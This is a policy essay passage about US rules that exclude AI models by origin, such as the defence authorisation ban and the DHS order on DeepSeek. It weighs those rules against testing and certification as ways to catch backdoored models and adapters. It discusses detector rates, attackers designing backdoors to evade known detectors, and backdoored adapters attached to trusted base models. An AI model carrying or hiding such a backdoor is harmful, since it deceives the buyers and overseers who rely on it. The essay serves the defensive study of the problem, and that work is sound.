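Two recent US rules depend entirely on provenance. The defence authorisation law for 2026 bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. According to the policy tracker ETO, the department had 30 days to remove these systems, and its contractors may not use them on its contracts. The law allows case-by-case waivers.

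The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has also ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. DHS issued the order in July and published it three months later, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the order also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek's technology. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

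A rule that excludes models by origin can be reasonable even when a model passes every test. A hostile government that could force a company to plant a backdoor could probably also have it designed to avoid known detectors. If the prior chance of a backdoor is 1 in 100 and the detector catches 20% of backdoors, a model that passes still has about a 1 in 120 chance of containing one. An agency that believed those numbers would be right to refuse the model for sensitive work.

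It's unclear whether the real numbers are close to these. DHS didn't specify the security threats behind its decision, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), so outsiders can't judge its prior. Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries call the ban an abuse of national security to suppress Chinese companies. China has an obvious interest in making that charge, but DHS could answer it more convincingly by publishing evidence.

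The rules are also hard to apply. Freshfields, a law firm, says that the defence ban requires contractors to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) says that DeepSeek is hard to track inside other companies' products. A lineage test could find a fine-tune of DeepSeek's weights, but it might miss a new model trained to imitate DeepSeek. Customers of a hosted product also have no weights to test.

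Origin rules also don't protect buyers when a stranger adds a backdoored adapter to an American base model, because the result still has an American base. Semgrep argues that buyers should worry about every model whose lineage they can't understand, "not just the ones built in a particular country". That seems right for most companies, which have more reason to fear fraudsters than foreign intelligence services.

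Besides excluding some models, the defence law orders the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the research institute LawAI. The department must also set security standards for AI, which Lawfare reports will become requirements in the relevant procurement contracts. Permitted models will therefore have to pass some checks, but passing them won't make a forbidden model acceptable.

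### Provenance, certification or both

Semgrep makes the strongest case for putting provenance first. It argues that engineers can take apart an ordinary program to find out what it does but can barely do this with a model. It dismisses benchmarks because developers can tune models to pass them. It therefore calls on AI companies to let independent outsiders examine their data, filtering and training.

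Semgrep's argument about weights is hard to dispute. But it understates the value of testing, since a developer can't easily tune a model to the insurer's private claims. It also exaggerates how well people understand ordinary software, because hardly anyone examines every part of a large program. Semgrep itself calls for independent evaluation as well as provenance, similar to the checks that auditors and penetration testers do on software.

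Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body test models before they go into critical systems. They also recommend provenance checks, careful data sourcing, filtering while the model runs, and continuous monitoring. These measures all seem reasonable, but the list doesn't help a buyer who can carry out only two of them decide which to choose.

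As a rough calculation, suppose a backdoor would cost the insurer £1 million and the prior is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is £1,000, so preventing it is worth at most that much. If the insurer rejects every flagged adapter, the 95% detector removes £950 of the expected loss. But it also has a 2% chance of rejecting a good adapter, which adds an expected cost of about £100 if a replacement costs £5,000. The scan is therefore worth about £850, or only about £100 against adaptive attackers.

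No insurer could build and calibrate a detector for £850. But if 1,000 companies use the same adapter, the scan is worth up to £850,000 to them in total, and one scan is enough because their files are identical. This is the best argument for a certification body, which could afford tests that no single buyer could. Each buyer would then only need to check the certificate and the hash.

Attackers could study any test a certifier published, its approval would cover only one file in one configuration, and buyers might read "passed these tests" as "safe". The nuclear industry limits this last risk by keeping accreditation narrow. A plant can accept a testing laboratory's accreditation instead of surveying the laboratory itself, but only if the accreditation covers the particular test and is based on an on-site assessment within the past 48 months. The laboratory can't subcontract the work. An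 AI certifier could adopt similar terms and list the file's hash, the tests and the date on each certificate.

A rule that puts provenance first would hurt small developers most, because few of them can offer audited training or a well-known name. Buyers do act on doubts about suppliers. In a survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of respondents said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance, though that is only about five of 18 people.

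Testing can also be unfair to honest uploaders, because most of the adapters it flags are clean. Before deleting a flagged adapter, a hub should offer the uploader a second test, or at least a chance to explain.

A small developer with no pedigree can still publish its data, code and settings. A buyer can then use them to train its own copy of the adapter, and has much less need to know who the developer is. This won't suit developers who want to sell the adapter or whose data is private. They could pay for a certificate, if anyone offers an affordable one, or use a proof of fine-tuning like Akgül and colleagues' system, which keeps the data secret. For a job where a mistake does little harm, such as sorting claims that a person will read anyway, the insurer can just test the adapter and use it.
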